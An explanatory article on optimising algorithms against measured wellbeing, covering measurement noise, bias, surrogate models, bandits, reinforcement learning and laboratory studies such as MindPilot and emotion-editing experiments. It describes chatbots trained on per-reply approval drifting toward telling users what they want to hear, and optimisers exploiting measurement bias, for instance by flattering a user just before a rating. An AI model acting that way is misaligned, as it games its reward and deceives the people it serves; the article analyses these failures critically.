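# Optimising against measured human wellbeing: noise, confounding and distortion of the measure

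## What does it mean to optimise against measured wellbeing?

Wellbeing, as philosophers use the word, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Optimising against measured wellbeing means letting an algorithm vary what people see, hear or are told, and keeping the variations that raise a measure of their wellbeing. A music service could do this with songs and mood ratings, a meditation app with reminders and stress scores, and a chatbot developer with replies and users' reports of how they are doing. The practice combines two older lines of work. Psychologists and statisticians have spent decades developing numerical measures of wellbeing. By 2023, close to 90% of the member states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to its guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing (OECD,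 2025). Computer scientists have developed general methods for increasing a chosen number.

### The loop

An algorithm gives a person an input, which can be an image, a song, a message or anything else it can vary. The input may change the person's wellbeing. An instrument, such as a question on a screen, a questionnaire or a sensor, then produces a score. The algorithm has no direct access to the person's wellbeing, so it uses this score to choose the next input.

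Suppose an app sends its user one suggestion each morning, such as going for a walk or ringing a friend, and collects a mood rating from 0 to 10 each evening. The user's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, so if they average 6, roughly two in three fall between 4 and 8. The developer wants the user's life to go better, but the algorithm that chooses the suggestions receives only the ratings.

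Write W for the user's wellbeing and M for the score. Then

M = W + e + b

where e is random error and b is systematic bias. Random error differs from one rating to the next and averages out to zero: the user taps 7 on an evening that might as easily have earned a 6. Bias leans the same way whenever the same conditions recur. The equation is a simplification, since it puts wellbeing on the same 0 to 10 scale as the rating, and nobody knows how to do that exactly. It does separate two kinds of error that need different remedies.

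Survey researchers know several sources of bias. People report higher wellbeing over the phone than face to face, according to the OECD, and a question about income or victimisation just before a wellbeing question can colour the answer. Whether this matters to an optimiser depends on what it compares. If the app tries a walk on one day and a phone call to a friend on another, the difference between the two scores is

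M₁ − M₂ = (W₁ − W₂) + (e₁ − e₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

and a bias that is the same for both suggestions cancels. So a user who habitually rounds up does no harm. Nor, for this purpose, does the kind of bias that troubles international research: *Cross-cultural validity of four quality of life scales* cites comparisons of the United States with Russia, and of Norway with Greenland, that hinted at cultural bias in a common life-satisfaction questionnaire. The damage comes from bias that varies with the input. Suppose the app delivered some suggestions by voice call and took the rating in the same way on those days. The telephone effect would then count in favour of whatever the app suggested by voice.

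### How the algorithm picks the next input

Gradient descent improves something in small steps, each in the direction in which the score's slope shows the fastest improvement. It needs an input that can vary by degrees. Let the app suggest a walk of x minutes, with x now at 20, and let the slope of the score at that point be 0.02 rating points per extra minute. The rule for one step is

new x = old x + (step size × slope)

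With a step size of 100, the next suggestion is 20 + 100 × 0.02 = 22 minutes. (Climbing a slope is strictly gradient ascent. Programmers usually put a minus sign in front of the score and descend.)

A single rating does not give the slope. If a user rates a day with a 20-minute walk at 6, that doesn't show how they would rate a day with a 21-minute walk. Engineers therefore train a surrogate model, which predicts the person's score from the input, and follow the model's slope. If the model predicts 6.00 for 20 minutes and 6.02 for 21, the slope is 0.02 per minute. The same method works for an image made of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The model gives a slope for each pixel, and a single step changes all the pixels slightly. However, the algorithm is now optimising a predicted score, which is further removed from wellbeing than the score itself.

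Many inputs have no slope, because nothing lies halfway between ringing a friend and going to bed early. For these a developer can use a contextual bandit, which picks one option at a time, given the situation, and learns from the immediate reward (the number that a learning algorithm tries to make large). Say that on rainy days the app has suggested a walk nine times, with an average rating of 6.0, and a call to a friend many times, with an average of 6.1. It suggests a walk once more and the user gives an 8. The new average for walks is 6.0 + (8 − 6.0)/10 = 6.2, which is higher than the average for calls. The app will now suggest walks on most rainy days, while still trying other options now and then in case the averages are misleading. They may well be misleading here, because a single rating one standard deviation above the average reversed the order.

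Reinforcement learning methods, which include bandits, learn which actions to take from the rewards that follow. Fuller versions also count later rewards. Suppose the app adds up the ratings for today's and tomorrow's evenings, and its current estimate for "go to bed early" is 12.0 points. The user goes to bed early, misses a party and rates the evening 5. The app's estimate for the evening after an early night is 7.5, which brings the total to 12.5. The algorithm moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards that total, to 12.05. A bandit would have counted only the 5 and lowered its estimate for the suggestion.

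Developers of chatbots already use reinforcement learning on human judgements. In the standard procedure, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, people compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes replies like it more likely. The reward is approval at the end of a turn. Anderson and colleagues think this suits coding or summarising but not advice on relationships and hard decisions, where what a user wants to hear often differs from what serves the user. They call on companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. They attribute the problem to the supply of rewards. Reports of regret or progress towards a goal come weeks later and are few and noisy, while approval is available at every turn, so optimisation tends to favour approval. One remedy they propose is to train a model to predict from the opening part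 of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, which would provide a reward at every step. This is another surrogate model. It can help to identify which reply deserves credit, but as they point out, somebody must still specify what a good outcome is.

### What the instruments capture

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (a sense of meaning, competence, autonomy and personal growth). No common instrument measures all three well and also produces a daily score.

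Experience sampling comes closest to measuring feelings as they occur. Researchers prompt people several times a day, usually by phone, to report how they feel at that moment. The app collects only one rating, in the evening, for the whole day. This is still within the 24 hours that the OECD recommends for questions about feelings, because memory distorts reports of longer periods. The OECD also advises separate questions for good and bad feelings, because a person can feel both very happy and very sad within a day. The app instead uses a single scale from bad to good, on which a day with a funeral and a reunion could get the same 5 as a day on which nothing happened.

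The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, measures life evaluation. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements, such as "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7, giving a total between 5 and 35, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* says that a total of 5 to 9 indicates extreme dissatisfaction and one of 31 to 35 extreme satisfaction. It also cites a correlation of 0.88 between the totals of university students who filled in the Icelandic version twice. This correlation estimates the scale's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. About 88% of the variation among those students was stable, and the rest was error or real change. A highly reliable scale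 can still be biased, because a bias that recurs at both sittings leaves the correlation intact. The statements also specify no time frame, as Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* notes. A total that hardly changes between sittings is useful for distinguishing between people, but poor for comparing the effects of suggestions made on different days.

*The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) presents a broader instrument, based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's division of wellbeing into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Butler and Kern began with hundreds of candidate questions and, over three studies with 7,188 participants, cut them to three for each of the five parts. Eight more questions cover overall wellbeing, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health. The result is a profile, but an optimiser needs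 one number, so someone has to choose how much each part counts. That choice can determine whether a change is scored as an improvement. If a suggestion raises accomplishment by 2 points and lowers relationships by 1, it is an improvement with equal weights but a loss if relationships count three times as much as accomplishment.

Clinical scales concentrate on the low end of wellbeing. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire on how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled a person over the past two weeks. The OECD explains that screening tools of this kind typically cover two or four weeks because nearly everyone feels sad or worried at times, and poor mental health is indicated by the persistence of these feelings. With a two-week window, the app would get about 26 separate scores a year, compared with 365 from the evening rating. Symptom scales also stop at zero, so they can't measure further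 improvement once a user has no symptoms. The World Health Organization's five-item index, the WHO-5, partly avoids this limit by using positive statements about mood, vitality and interest in things, with answers from 0 to 5. According to *Development and Validation of the Relational Needs Satisfaction Scale*, clinicians use it to screen for depression and to measure outcomes in trials.

Finally, a developer can measure wellbeing without asking questions, using signs such as facial expression from a camera, pitch and pace from a voice, or heart rate and skin conductance from a wristband. Language models can also infer emotions from what users write, though with caveats, as Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo note in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. Such signs are attractive as rewards because they arrive continuously and require no effort from the user. But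 they are ambiguous. A racing heart can come from fear, delight or climbing stairs, and people sometimes smile out of politeness. Developers also have to convert the signs into a wellbeing score, usually with a model trained on people's own reports, so errors in those reports carry over into the score.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

All these instruments are proxies for wellbeing, but philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the usual three families of theory. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain, and desire theorists that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, can be good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they fulfil. Parfit (1984),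 in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, borrows a case on which these accounts can disagree. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. If we treat the drug and its absence as two inputs, simple hedonism ranks the drug higher, since euphoria is the more pleasant state. A desire theory ranks its absence higher, since Freud wanted to go without it. An objective list that includes rational activity may give the same ranking as the desire theory, and might do so even if Freud had begged for the drug.

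An optimiser working from Freud's hourly mood ratings would have given him the drug. Choosing a score therefore means choosing a target. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs momentary feeling with hedonism, and life satisfaction with a desire theory that counts only "global" desires, those about one's life as a whole. The two scores differ in practice, since a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises momentary feeling.

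An example from Parfit explains the restriction to global desires. He imagines an injection that gives no pleasure but leaves you with an intense desire for another dose every morning, which you can always fulfil because the supply is free and endless. If wellbeing were the running total of fulfilled desires, the addiction would make your life go better, even though you would prefer never to have become an addict. Training a chatbot on approval of each reply optimises for something close to that running total. The Satisfaction with Life Scale comes closer to measuring the global preference.

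Some of what might matter to wellbeing can't be detected by any of the instruments. On one of the desire theories that Parfit discusses, a person who strongly wants not to be deceived has a worse life if others deceive him, even if he never finds out. His mood rating, questionnaire answers and pulse would be the same whether or not he was deceived. A hedonist will reply that a deception he never discovers cannot have harmed him, so how much a self-report can miss depends on which account of wellbeing is right.

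The app's mood rating has some philosophical support. Kriegel argues in *Mood and Wellbeing* that mood is more central to wellbeing than either pleasure or desire, and that certain patterns of mood across a life are enough to make it a good one, though one evening's rating records only a small part of such a pattern. The three accounts also overlap heavily. According to the Happier Lives Institute, somebody who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high wellbeing on every plausible theory. The philosophical dispute may therefore matter very little for an app that chooses between a walk and a phone call. It matters more when the app can choose from a wider range of inputs, because a search for the highest mood rating can then arrive at something like Freud's drug.

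### Noise, confounding and distortion

Three problems make a wellbeing score an unreliable guide to whether a person's life is improving, and the simplest is noise. If walks really raise the user's mood by 0.3 points, but the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the benefit will be hard to detect for a long time, and the algorithm may settle on the wrong suggestion before then.

Confounding arises when something affects both the choice of input and the score. If the app suggests walks mainly on sunny days, and sunshine lifts the user's mood, walks will seem to improve mood more than they do, even if the ratings are perfectly accurate. A rise in the ratings over several months can also have other explanations, such as response shift, in which the user starts using the scale differently without feeling any different.

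Distortion comes from the optimisation itself. An algorithm that searches for high values of M will take them whether they come from W or from b, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find inputs that raise the bias, such as a suggestion that flatters the user just before the rating. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the Gradient essay's example, a wellbeing score that leaves out autonomy rewards systems for making people happy by reducing their control over their own lives. Lehman and Ngo favour measuring wellbeing but do not want the measures to become direct targets of optimisation, which is what the loop makes them. Distortion remains even when more data has removed the noise and better design has removed much of the confounding.

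## Can gradient descent or reinforcement learning tune what a person feels?

In laboratory experiments, algorithms have found pictures that people rate as more frightening or more pleasant than the ones the search began with. The searches ran for about ten rounds, and the scores were immediate reactions to a picture. It is much less clear whether the same methods can change how a person feels beyond that first reaction.

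Gradient descent needs a slope, and all these experiments had to get round the fact that nobody can calculate one directly for a person. With a neural network, a computer can work backwards from the output through every calculation to find how much each part of the input contributed. With a person, the app records only the suggestion and the rating.

The obvious way to estimate the slope is to change one thing slightly and ask the person for another rating. This might work for a single number, such as the length of a walk. But image software often describes a picture with about a thousand numbers, so a single step of gradient descent would take about a thousand extra ratings, or nearly three years at one rating an evening. The effect of each small change would also be tiny compared with the noise in the ratings. Researchers therefore use methods that need fewer ratings.

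### Searching without a slope

One option is to follow the slope of a surrogate model and refit the model after each new rating. This works only if the model is accurate for the inputs the app is about to try, which the user usually hasn't rated yet.

Evolutionary search works without estimating a slope. Suppose the app writes eight versions of its morning message and the user rates them all. The algorithm keeps the best, mixes their features and adds random changes to produce eight new versions. It can work from the ranking alone, so it doesn't matter whether the user's favourite got a 7 or a 10. However, it may need many generations, because it doesn't use the size of the differences between ratings.

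Bayesian optimisation also uses a surrogate model, but one that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. When choosing what to try next, the algorithm favours inputs with high predictions and high uncertainty. If the model predicts 6.2 ± 0.1 for a walk and 6.0 ± 0.5 for singing, a common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 6.3 for the walk and 6.5 for singing. The app suggests singing because trying it would provide more information. This method works well with a handful of adjustable quantities but less well with a thousand, because nearly every prediction is then uncertain.

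Policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, take the slope of something else. The algorithm chooses at random according to a set of probabilities (its policy), and it can calculate exactly how those probabilities depend on its own settings. Let the app choose between a walk and a phone call, and let a single number θ set the probability p of suggesting a walk, with θ = 0 giving p = 0.5. After each day with a walk, the rule is

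new θ = old θ + step size × (rating − average rating) × slope of log p

At p = 0.5 the slope of log p is also 0.5. Suppose the user rates the day at 8, which is 2 points above average. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of a walk rises to about 0.525. A rating of 4 would have lowered it to about 0.475. The rule uses only the ratings and the algorithm's own values, so it doesn't need the slope of the user's response. But a rating that is 2 points high by luck moves the probability as far as one that is 2 points high because walks help, so the algorithm needs many ratings for the luck to average out.

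### MindPilot

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, combined a surrogate's slope with evolutionary search. Their system represents each picture by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers in which similar pictures have similar values. It turns embeddings into new pictures with a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise from it step by step. After each round the system fits a surrogate to the pictures and rewards so far, and moves the embedding along the surrogate's slope:

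ẑ* = z − η∇f̂(z)

Here z is the embedding of the current picture, and ẑ* is the embedding the generator aims for next. The surrogate's predicted reward is f̂(z), and ∇f̂(z) is the slope of that prediction in each of the embedding's 1,024 numbers. The step size η shrinks over the procedure. As written, the minus sign moves the picture towards a lower predicted reward. For the rule to raise the reward, either the rewards must enter with their sign reversed or the minus should be a plus.

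The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the reward for a new input from the rewards of similar inputs:

f̂(z) = k(z, Z)ᵀ (K(Z, Z) + λI)⁻¹ y

Z contains the embeddings of the pictures tried so far, and y contains their rewards. The list k(z, Z) holds the similarity of the current picture to each earlier one. The table K(Z, Z) holds the similarities among the earlier pictures, so that two near-duplicates don't count as two separate pieces of evidence. I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and λ is a constant that keeps the model from fitting the ratings too closely.

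The app's walks show how this works with one number in place of 1,024. Suppose the user's average rating is 6, and they rated a day with a 10-minute walk at 5.5 and a day with a 30-minute walk at 6.5, so y is −0.5 and +0.5 relative to the average. Let the similarity of two walks d minutes apart be exp(−d²/200), which is 0.61 for walks 10 minutes apart and 0.14 for walks 20 minutes apart. A 20-minute walk is equally similar to both, so the two ratings cancel and the prediction is 6. A slightly longer walk is more similar to the 30-minute one, so the prediction rises. If λ is 0, which makes no allowance for noise in the ratings, the slope at 20 minutes is 0.07 points per extra minute. If λ is 1, it is about 0.03. The app lengthens the walk in both cases, but by a smaller step when λ allows for noise.

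Besides following the slope, MindPilot recombines the embeddings of high-scoring pictures, adds unused pictures so that the search doesn't get stuck, and keeps the best pictures for the next round.

Li and colleagues built the system mainly for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In most of their tests, the reward was the similarity between the EEG response to a picture and a target response. Because recording is slow and expensive, they often replaced the volunteer with a network that predicts EEG from pictures. The better networks' predictions correlated with real recordings at about 0.33, and noise in the recordings limits that correlation to an estimated maximum of about 0.39.

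With EEG as the target, they did compare the system with random guidance. After ten rounds, its pictures had an average similarity of 0.71 to the picture that had produced the target response, compared with 0.57 under random guidance. They also compared MindPilot with other search methods on an EEG similarity score, apparently using predicted brain responses rather than volunteers. The table gives some of the scores by the number of pictures each method could try.

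| Method | 5 pictures | 50 pictures | 200 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindPilot (closed loop) | 0.521 | 0.533 | 0.534 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.524 |
| Evolutionary search (CMA-ES) | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.523 |
| Policy gradient (DDPO) | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences (D3PO) | 0.514 | 0.550 | 0.519 |

The standard deviations are mostly around 0.01, so many of these differences are small. MindPilot has no advantage over Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search with five pictures, and does better than them only as the number grows. D3PO has the highest score in the table at 50 pictures but falls behind three of the other four methods at 200, which suggests that luck plays a part. Random guidance scored about 0.52 on what seems to be the same measure in a neighbouring test, so several of the methods may have done little better than chance.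 A volunteer would probably have the patience for the smallest number of pictures in the table but not the largest.

The emotion task used people's own ratings as feedback instead of EEG. Ten participants saw each picture for two seconds and then rated the feeling it evoked, from 0 for sad or unpleasant to 1 for happy or pleasant. The system could pick from a pool of 127 pictures, 105 of them from a database with established emotional ratings, or generate new ones. The mean rating rose from 0.45 at the first step to 0.60 at the tenth. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 between the surrogate's predictions and the ratings, but only for one participant.

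A rise of 0.15 would be 1.5 points out of 10 on the app's scale. Li and colleagues report no comparison condition for this task, and the random-guidance test covers only EEG targets. The result therefore shows that people gave higher ratings at the end of the session than at the start, but not how much of the rise the optimiser caused. Participants knew the goals of the study, and they may have become more generous or used the scale differently during the session. If they had also gone through ten steps with randomly chosen pictures, the difference between the two sequences would have accounted for both possibilities.

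Even a comparison with randomly chosen pictures would not show whether the surrogate did anything useful. The pool contained both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so simply showing more pictures like the ones a person had rated highly would probably have raised the mean too, as would starting with pictures that other people had rated as pleasant. To show that the system tunes pictures to an individual, Li and colleagues would have to show people pictures optimised for somebody else and find that they liked these less than the ones optimised for them.

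### Fear, sweat and brain signals

A search for frightening pictures provides better evidence that optimisation can change a reported feeling. Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024), in *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, showed AI-generated pictures of animals to 20 participants, who rated their fear on a 10-point scale. The evolutionary search ran for ten generations of eight pictures each. It selected pictures by the fear ratings in one condition, by skin conductance (which rises when people sweat) in another, and by random numbers in the control condition.

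Over the last three generations, the search that used fear ratings produced pictures that people rated 1.67 points more frightening than those in the control condition. Boredom or growing familiarity with the scale can't easily explain this, because the control condition had just as many pictures and ratings. The search that used fear ratings also tended towards insects, while the random search tended towards mammals.

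The algorithm worked only after the researchers narrowed its search. When it could vary all 768 numbers that describe a picture in their system, it failed to settle on anything. So they took 2,700 animal pictures, found the 80 directions in which these differed most, and let the algorithm search only those. It then settled on a kind of animal within about six generations. The researchers had decided in advance that the answer would be an animal, and fear of insects is well known, so it is not very surprising that the most frightening animals resembled insects.

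The skin-conductance search is more relevant to measuring wellbeing with a wristband. Its pictures were no more frightening than the control pictures, with a difference of 0.05 points. The sensor may have been too noisy to guide the search, although this search also tended towards insects, which suggests that the signal carried some information. Valevicius and colleagues conclude that the pictures showed the right kind of animal but lacked whatever makes an animal consciously frightening. If so, the body was responding to something other than what people meant by fear, and an optimiser that used only the wristband would not have detected the difference. Their paper gives no figures on whether skin conductance itself went up.

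Rewards could also come from the brain instead of the skin. In *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*, Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) used EEG to find out which faces a person found attractive. They connected the recordings to a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't tell from real ones. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, the network first created hundreds of artificial portraits. Thirty volunteers looked at these one at a time and paid attention to the faces they found attractive, without pressing a button or giving a rating. This removes the effort of rating, but the brain responses identified a preference, which is narrower than feeling well. A person can find a face attractive while in a terrible mood.

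Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, can locate brain activity more precisely than EEG. Kasahara, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system*, proposed combining it with generative AI, and Valevicius and colleagues suggest it as the next step for their fear experiment. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, ran a simple version with reinforcement learning. Ten participants looked at a flickering checkerboard while the algorithm adjusted its contrast and flicker rate. The reward was activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. A run of 35 trials, each with 5 seconds of flicker and 11 seconds of rest, took a little over nine minutes.

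The algorithm kept a table of estimated rewards for each combination of settings. Each of the ten participants completed two runs, and in all 20 the combination with the highest estimated reward at the end had the highest contrast. This is what vision research would predict, and it shows that reinforcement learning can find a strong effect from noisy brain scans within minutes. The results for flicker speed were much less consistent. Only four participants got the same best speed in both runs, and for five it switched between the slowest and the fastest setting. Speed may have made little difference to these people, or 35 trials may have been too few to detect the difference. Either way, the algorithm reliably tuned only one of the two quantities it could adjust. Gallitto and colleagues didn't try to change or measure anybody's feelings.

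A brain signal also has to correspond to the feeling that the optimiser is meant to improve. Li and colleagues warn that quite different pictures can evoke similar EEG responses, so matching a target response does not guarantee the same experience. In systems that use brain activity to control a painful stimulus, the brain also adapts to being decoded, which can interfere with the control signal. A surrogate model fitted at the beginning of a session may then no longer predict how the person responds.

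### Following the slope of an emotion predictor

Researchers can train a network beforehand and follow its gradient, instead of fitting a surrogate to each person during the experiment. This is gradient descent in the full sense, and it needs no ratings while the search runs. However, real people may not respond as the network predicts.

An early test used an image-recognition network that had learned nothing about emotions. In *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli* (2024), researchers at the University of Notre Dame started from grey noise and repeatedly changed the image in the direction that most increased the activity of one layer of the network, until the image stopped changing. The resulting "deep dream" images are swirling patterns without recognisable content. The team made five for each of 144 layers and sublayers, 720 in all, and 150 people each rated 48 of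 them from 0 to 100 on valence (how unhappy or happy they felt) and arousal (how calm or excited they felt).

Some layers gave pictures that people rated clearly above or below neutral. With 144 layers and two scales there were 288 comparisons, so a few of these layers may have stood out by chance. The ratings showed no steady trend from the early layers, which respond to simple shapes, to the later ones, which respond to objects. Simple properties such as hue and visual clutter explained 37% of the variation in average arousal, but they did not significantly predict valence. It seems easier to make an abstract picture exciting than to make it pleasant. This is a problem for anyone trying to improve wellbeing, because valence is closer than arousal to feeling good.

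The ratings also show a problem with optimising for the average viewer. Some pictures made one group feel calm and happy and another feel excited and unhappy. The average of their ratings may be close to neutral, so an algorithm optimising for that average would pass over a picture that half the viewers like. An algorithm that learned about each viewer separately could show it to the viewers who like it, but would need enough ratings from each person. The study did neither, because it didn't use the ratings to make the pictures.

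In *Regressor-Guided Generative Image Editing Balances User Emotions to Reduce Time Spent Online* (2025), Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues collected 20,460 pictures that people had already rated for valence and arousal, scaled the ratings from 0 to 1, and trained a network to predict them. On pictures it hadn't seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for valence and 0.12 for arousal. The researchers then used the network's gradient to edit photographs. To make social media less gripping, they set the target at neutral valence (0.5) and the lowest arousal (0).

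They tried three kinds of editing. Parametric optimisation adjusts things like brightness, contrast, colour and blur. Style optimisation changes a list of numbers that describes the picture's colours and textures while leaving its content alone. Both look for the edit that minimises

w₁ × (change from the original) + w₂ × (distance of the predicted emotion from the target)

where w₁ and w₂ set the balance between leaving the picture alone and changing its emotional effect. The third method uses a diffusion model. It turns the photograph back into noise and then regenerates it, with a caption to preserve the content and the slope of an emotion predictor to push each step towards the target. This method can change what the picture shows. It makes people look older, covers bare skin with clothes, and makes animals less cute.

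All three methods worked, judged by the network's own predictions. On a standard collection of photographs, parametric and style optimisation lowered predicted arousal more than the diffusion method did. Fifty-six people then rated 12 other photographs, each in its original form, in greyscale and in the three edited versions.

Only the diffusion edits changed both of the viewers' ratings in the intended direction. They lowered arousal by 0.45 standard deviations and raised valence by 1.51, which moved the average from slightly unpleasant to close to the neutral midpoint. Parametric and style optimisation were both predicted to reduce arousal, according to the network's output, but neither did so significantly. Parametric optimisation had no significant effect on valence either, and style optimisation made the pictures less pleasant, which moved them away from the target. Removing the colour,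 with no predictor or optimisation, reduced arousal by 0.68 standard deviations.

The predictor may have failed for two of the methods because they produced pictures unlike the ordinary photographs on which its average error is about 0.1. An optimiser changes a photograph in whatever way improves the prediction, which can easily introduce colour casts and contrasts that hardly occur in the training pictures. The network's prediction for such a picture may be far too favourable, and the search will select the picture because of that error. A diffusion model tends to keep its results looking like real photographs, where the predictor is more reliable. A simpler explanation is that the two methods had little effect on people's emotions because they leave the content alone. Psychologists have found that content affects emotions more than colour or brightness does. The experiment can't separate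 these explanations, but in both cases only the human ratings revealed the problem.

The researchers chose six unpleasant and six pleasant photographs for the diffusion edits, so an average close to neutral could mean that each picture became neutral, or that some remained unpleasant and others pleasant. The large rise in valence shows that the edits changed people's reactions, but not that each picture reached the target.

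### From a picture to a mood

Gebhardt and colleagues then tested whether such edits affect people over a few minutes of browsing. They made eight edited versions of each of 268 pictures, chose the best by hand and put them into a social media feed. Each of 188 people saw this feed, the same feed with the original pictures, or a greyscale version, and could move on to another feed after 30 seconds. The edited pictures shortened the time people spent on the first feed by about 0.4 standard deviations, and greyscale shortened it by about as much.

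This result depends on excluding nine people who stayed on the first feed for the full five minutes. Gebhardt and colleagues excluded them because they seemed not to be following the instructions. However, six of the nine had seen the diffusion edits, and if the edits were meant to make people leave sooner, they failed most completely for these six. With all nine included, the groups do not differ significantly.

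The emotional ratings are more relevant to wellbeing than the browsing time. Participants rated their valence and arousal after leaving the first feed, and neither rating differed significantly between people who saw edited pictures and people who saw the originals. This comparison was less sensitive than the earlier one because different people saw each version, and people vary a lot in how they use a rating scale. Still, edits that had clearly changed reactions to single pictures had no detectable effect on how people said they felt after a few minutes of looking at a feed of edited pictures.

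A similar gap could exist in MindPilot's emotion task. Participants had to rate a picture highly if it evoked "positive, warm, or happy feelings". Someone can recognise a picture of a puppy as a happy one and rate it highly without becoming any happier. Li and colleagues report no measure of whether participants' mood had improved by the end of the session.

Gallitto and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could eventually produce text, video or music to reduce pain or anxiety. None of the search methods is specific to pictures, but other inputs take longer to test. The fear experiment needed 80 pictures for each search, and playing 80 three-minute songs would take four hours. How a listener feels at the end of a song also depends partly on the songs before it, so the algorithm would have to learn the effects of sequences of songs, which far outnumber the songs themselves.

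Time is an even bigger problem when treating depression with electrical brain stimulation. A closed-loop stimulator typically records brain activity and delivers a current when it detects a pattern that clinicians have linked to the patient's symptoms. The clinicians choose both the pattern and the current, so the device does not search for the current that would help the patient most. A search would have to vary the current and wait for the symptoms to respond. If symptoms were measured with a questionnaire like the PHQ-9, which asks about the past two weeks, ten rounds would take 20 weeks even if each round tried only one setting.

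The app that suggests walks and phone calls is somewhere in between. It gets one rating each evening, so a search as long as the one for frightening pictures would take 80 days. The laboratory volunteers were also reacting to something they had seen seconds earlier, with little else going on. The app's user gives a rating hours after the morning's suggestion, and that rating is also affected by work, the weather and everyone the user met that day.

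## What happened when mood, stress or satisfaction was the reward in daily life?

One-minute exercises have lowered people's reported stress in daily life, even when a computer picked the exercises at random. It is still unclear whether an algorithm that learns from these reports can pick better exercises. Developers of some other health apps have rewarded their algorithms for step counts or app use instead of how people feel. A social media experiment that changed what thousands of people saw found no effect on their wellbeing.

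### A bandit inside a phone app

The learning algorithm in a health app trial is usually a contextual bandit. Most use Thompson sampling, as Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. At each decision point, the bandit picks an option to suit the context, such as the time of day, the weather and the user's recent behaviour, and then learns from the reward.

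Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each option as well as an average. It draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few ratings has a wide range, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is chosen again.

Suppose the mood app starts with the same estimate for a walk and a phone call: an average rating of 6, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1. A single rating has a standard deviation of 2. To combine the two, the app weights each by one over its squared standard deviation, which gives the old estimate a weight of 1 and the new rating a weight of ¼. If the user rates the first day with a walk at 8, the new estimate for walks is

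(1 × 6 + ¼ × 8) / (1 + ¼) = 6.4

and the uncertainty shrinks to 0.89. Three days might go like this:

| Day | Draw for walk | Draw for call | Suggestion | Rating | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.7 | walk | 8 | walk 6.4 ± 0.89 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.8 | call | 5 | call 5.8 ± 0.89 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | walk | 7 | walk 6.5 ± 0.82 |

On the fourth day, the app has about a 72% chance of suggesting a walk, which is also the probability, given its current estimates, that walks are the better option. The rating of 8 on the first day raised the estimate for walks by only 0.4 points, because the calculation allows for the noise in a single rating.

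The app could account for rain by keeping separate estimates for wet and dry days, but each set would then receive only some of the ratings. Developers usually fit a statistical model that shares information between contexts instead. Gonzalez and colleagues' model also shares it between people, so a new user benefits from what earlier users did.

The random draws also let researchers estimate afterwards whether a suggestion worked, because they know the probability of each one. Micro-randomised trials, which randomise the intervention at each of many moments, allow the same kind of estimate.

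### Stress-coping exercises for parents

*Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi, 2024) used the fall in reported stress after an exercise as the reward. For four weeks, a WhatsApp chatbot contacted 29 parents of young children up to three times each weekday and asked whether they had a minute. Those who did rated their stress from 1 to 7, tried an exercise such as deep breathing, and rated their stress again ten minutes later.

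The chatbot used two learning systems. One used data from the phone's sensors to predict when a parent would accept an exercise, and learned from parents' answers about the timing. The other, called PCAR (Personalized, Context-Aware Recommender), chose the exercise and learned from how much the parent's stress fell.

Earlier researchers had found that bandits tended to settle on the same few exercises, which then became less effective. PCAR therefore models the reward for an exercise as depending on how recently the chatbot has used it. It keeps a count for each exercise. The count for breathing, for example, is −3 if the last three rounds all used it and 3 if three rounds have passed without it. Unlike a bandit, PCAR also takes later rewards into account, so it can hold an exercise back until people are ready for it again.

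A four-week study yields few ratings, so PCAR uses each one to update many estimates. A rating for an exercise updates the estimates for every history with the same count for that exercise. PCAR also describes exercises by attributes, such as whether they involve the body and whether people can do them indoors, so a rating for yoga also changes its estimates for other physical exercises.

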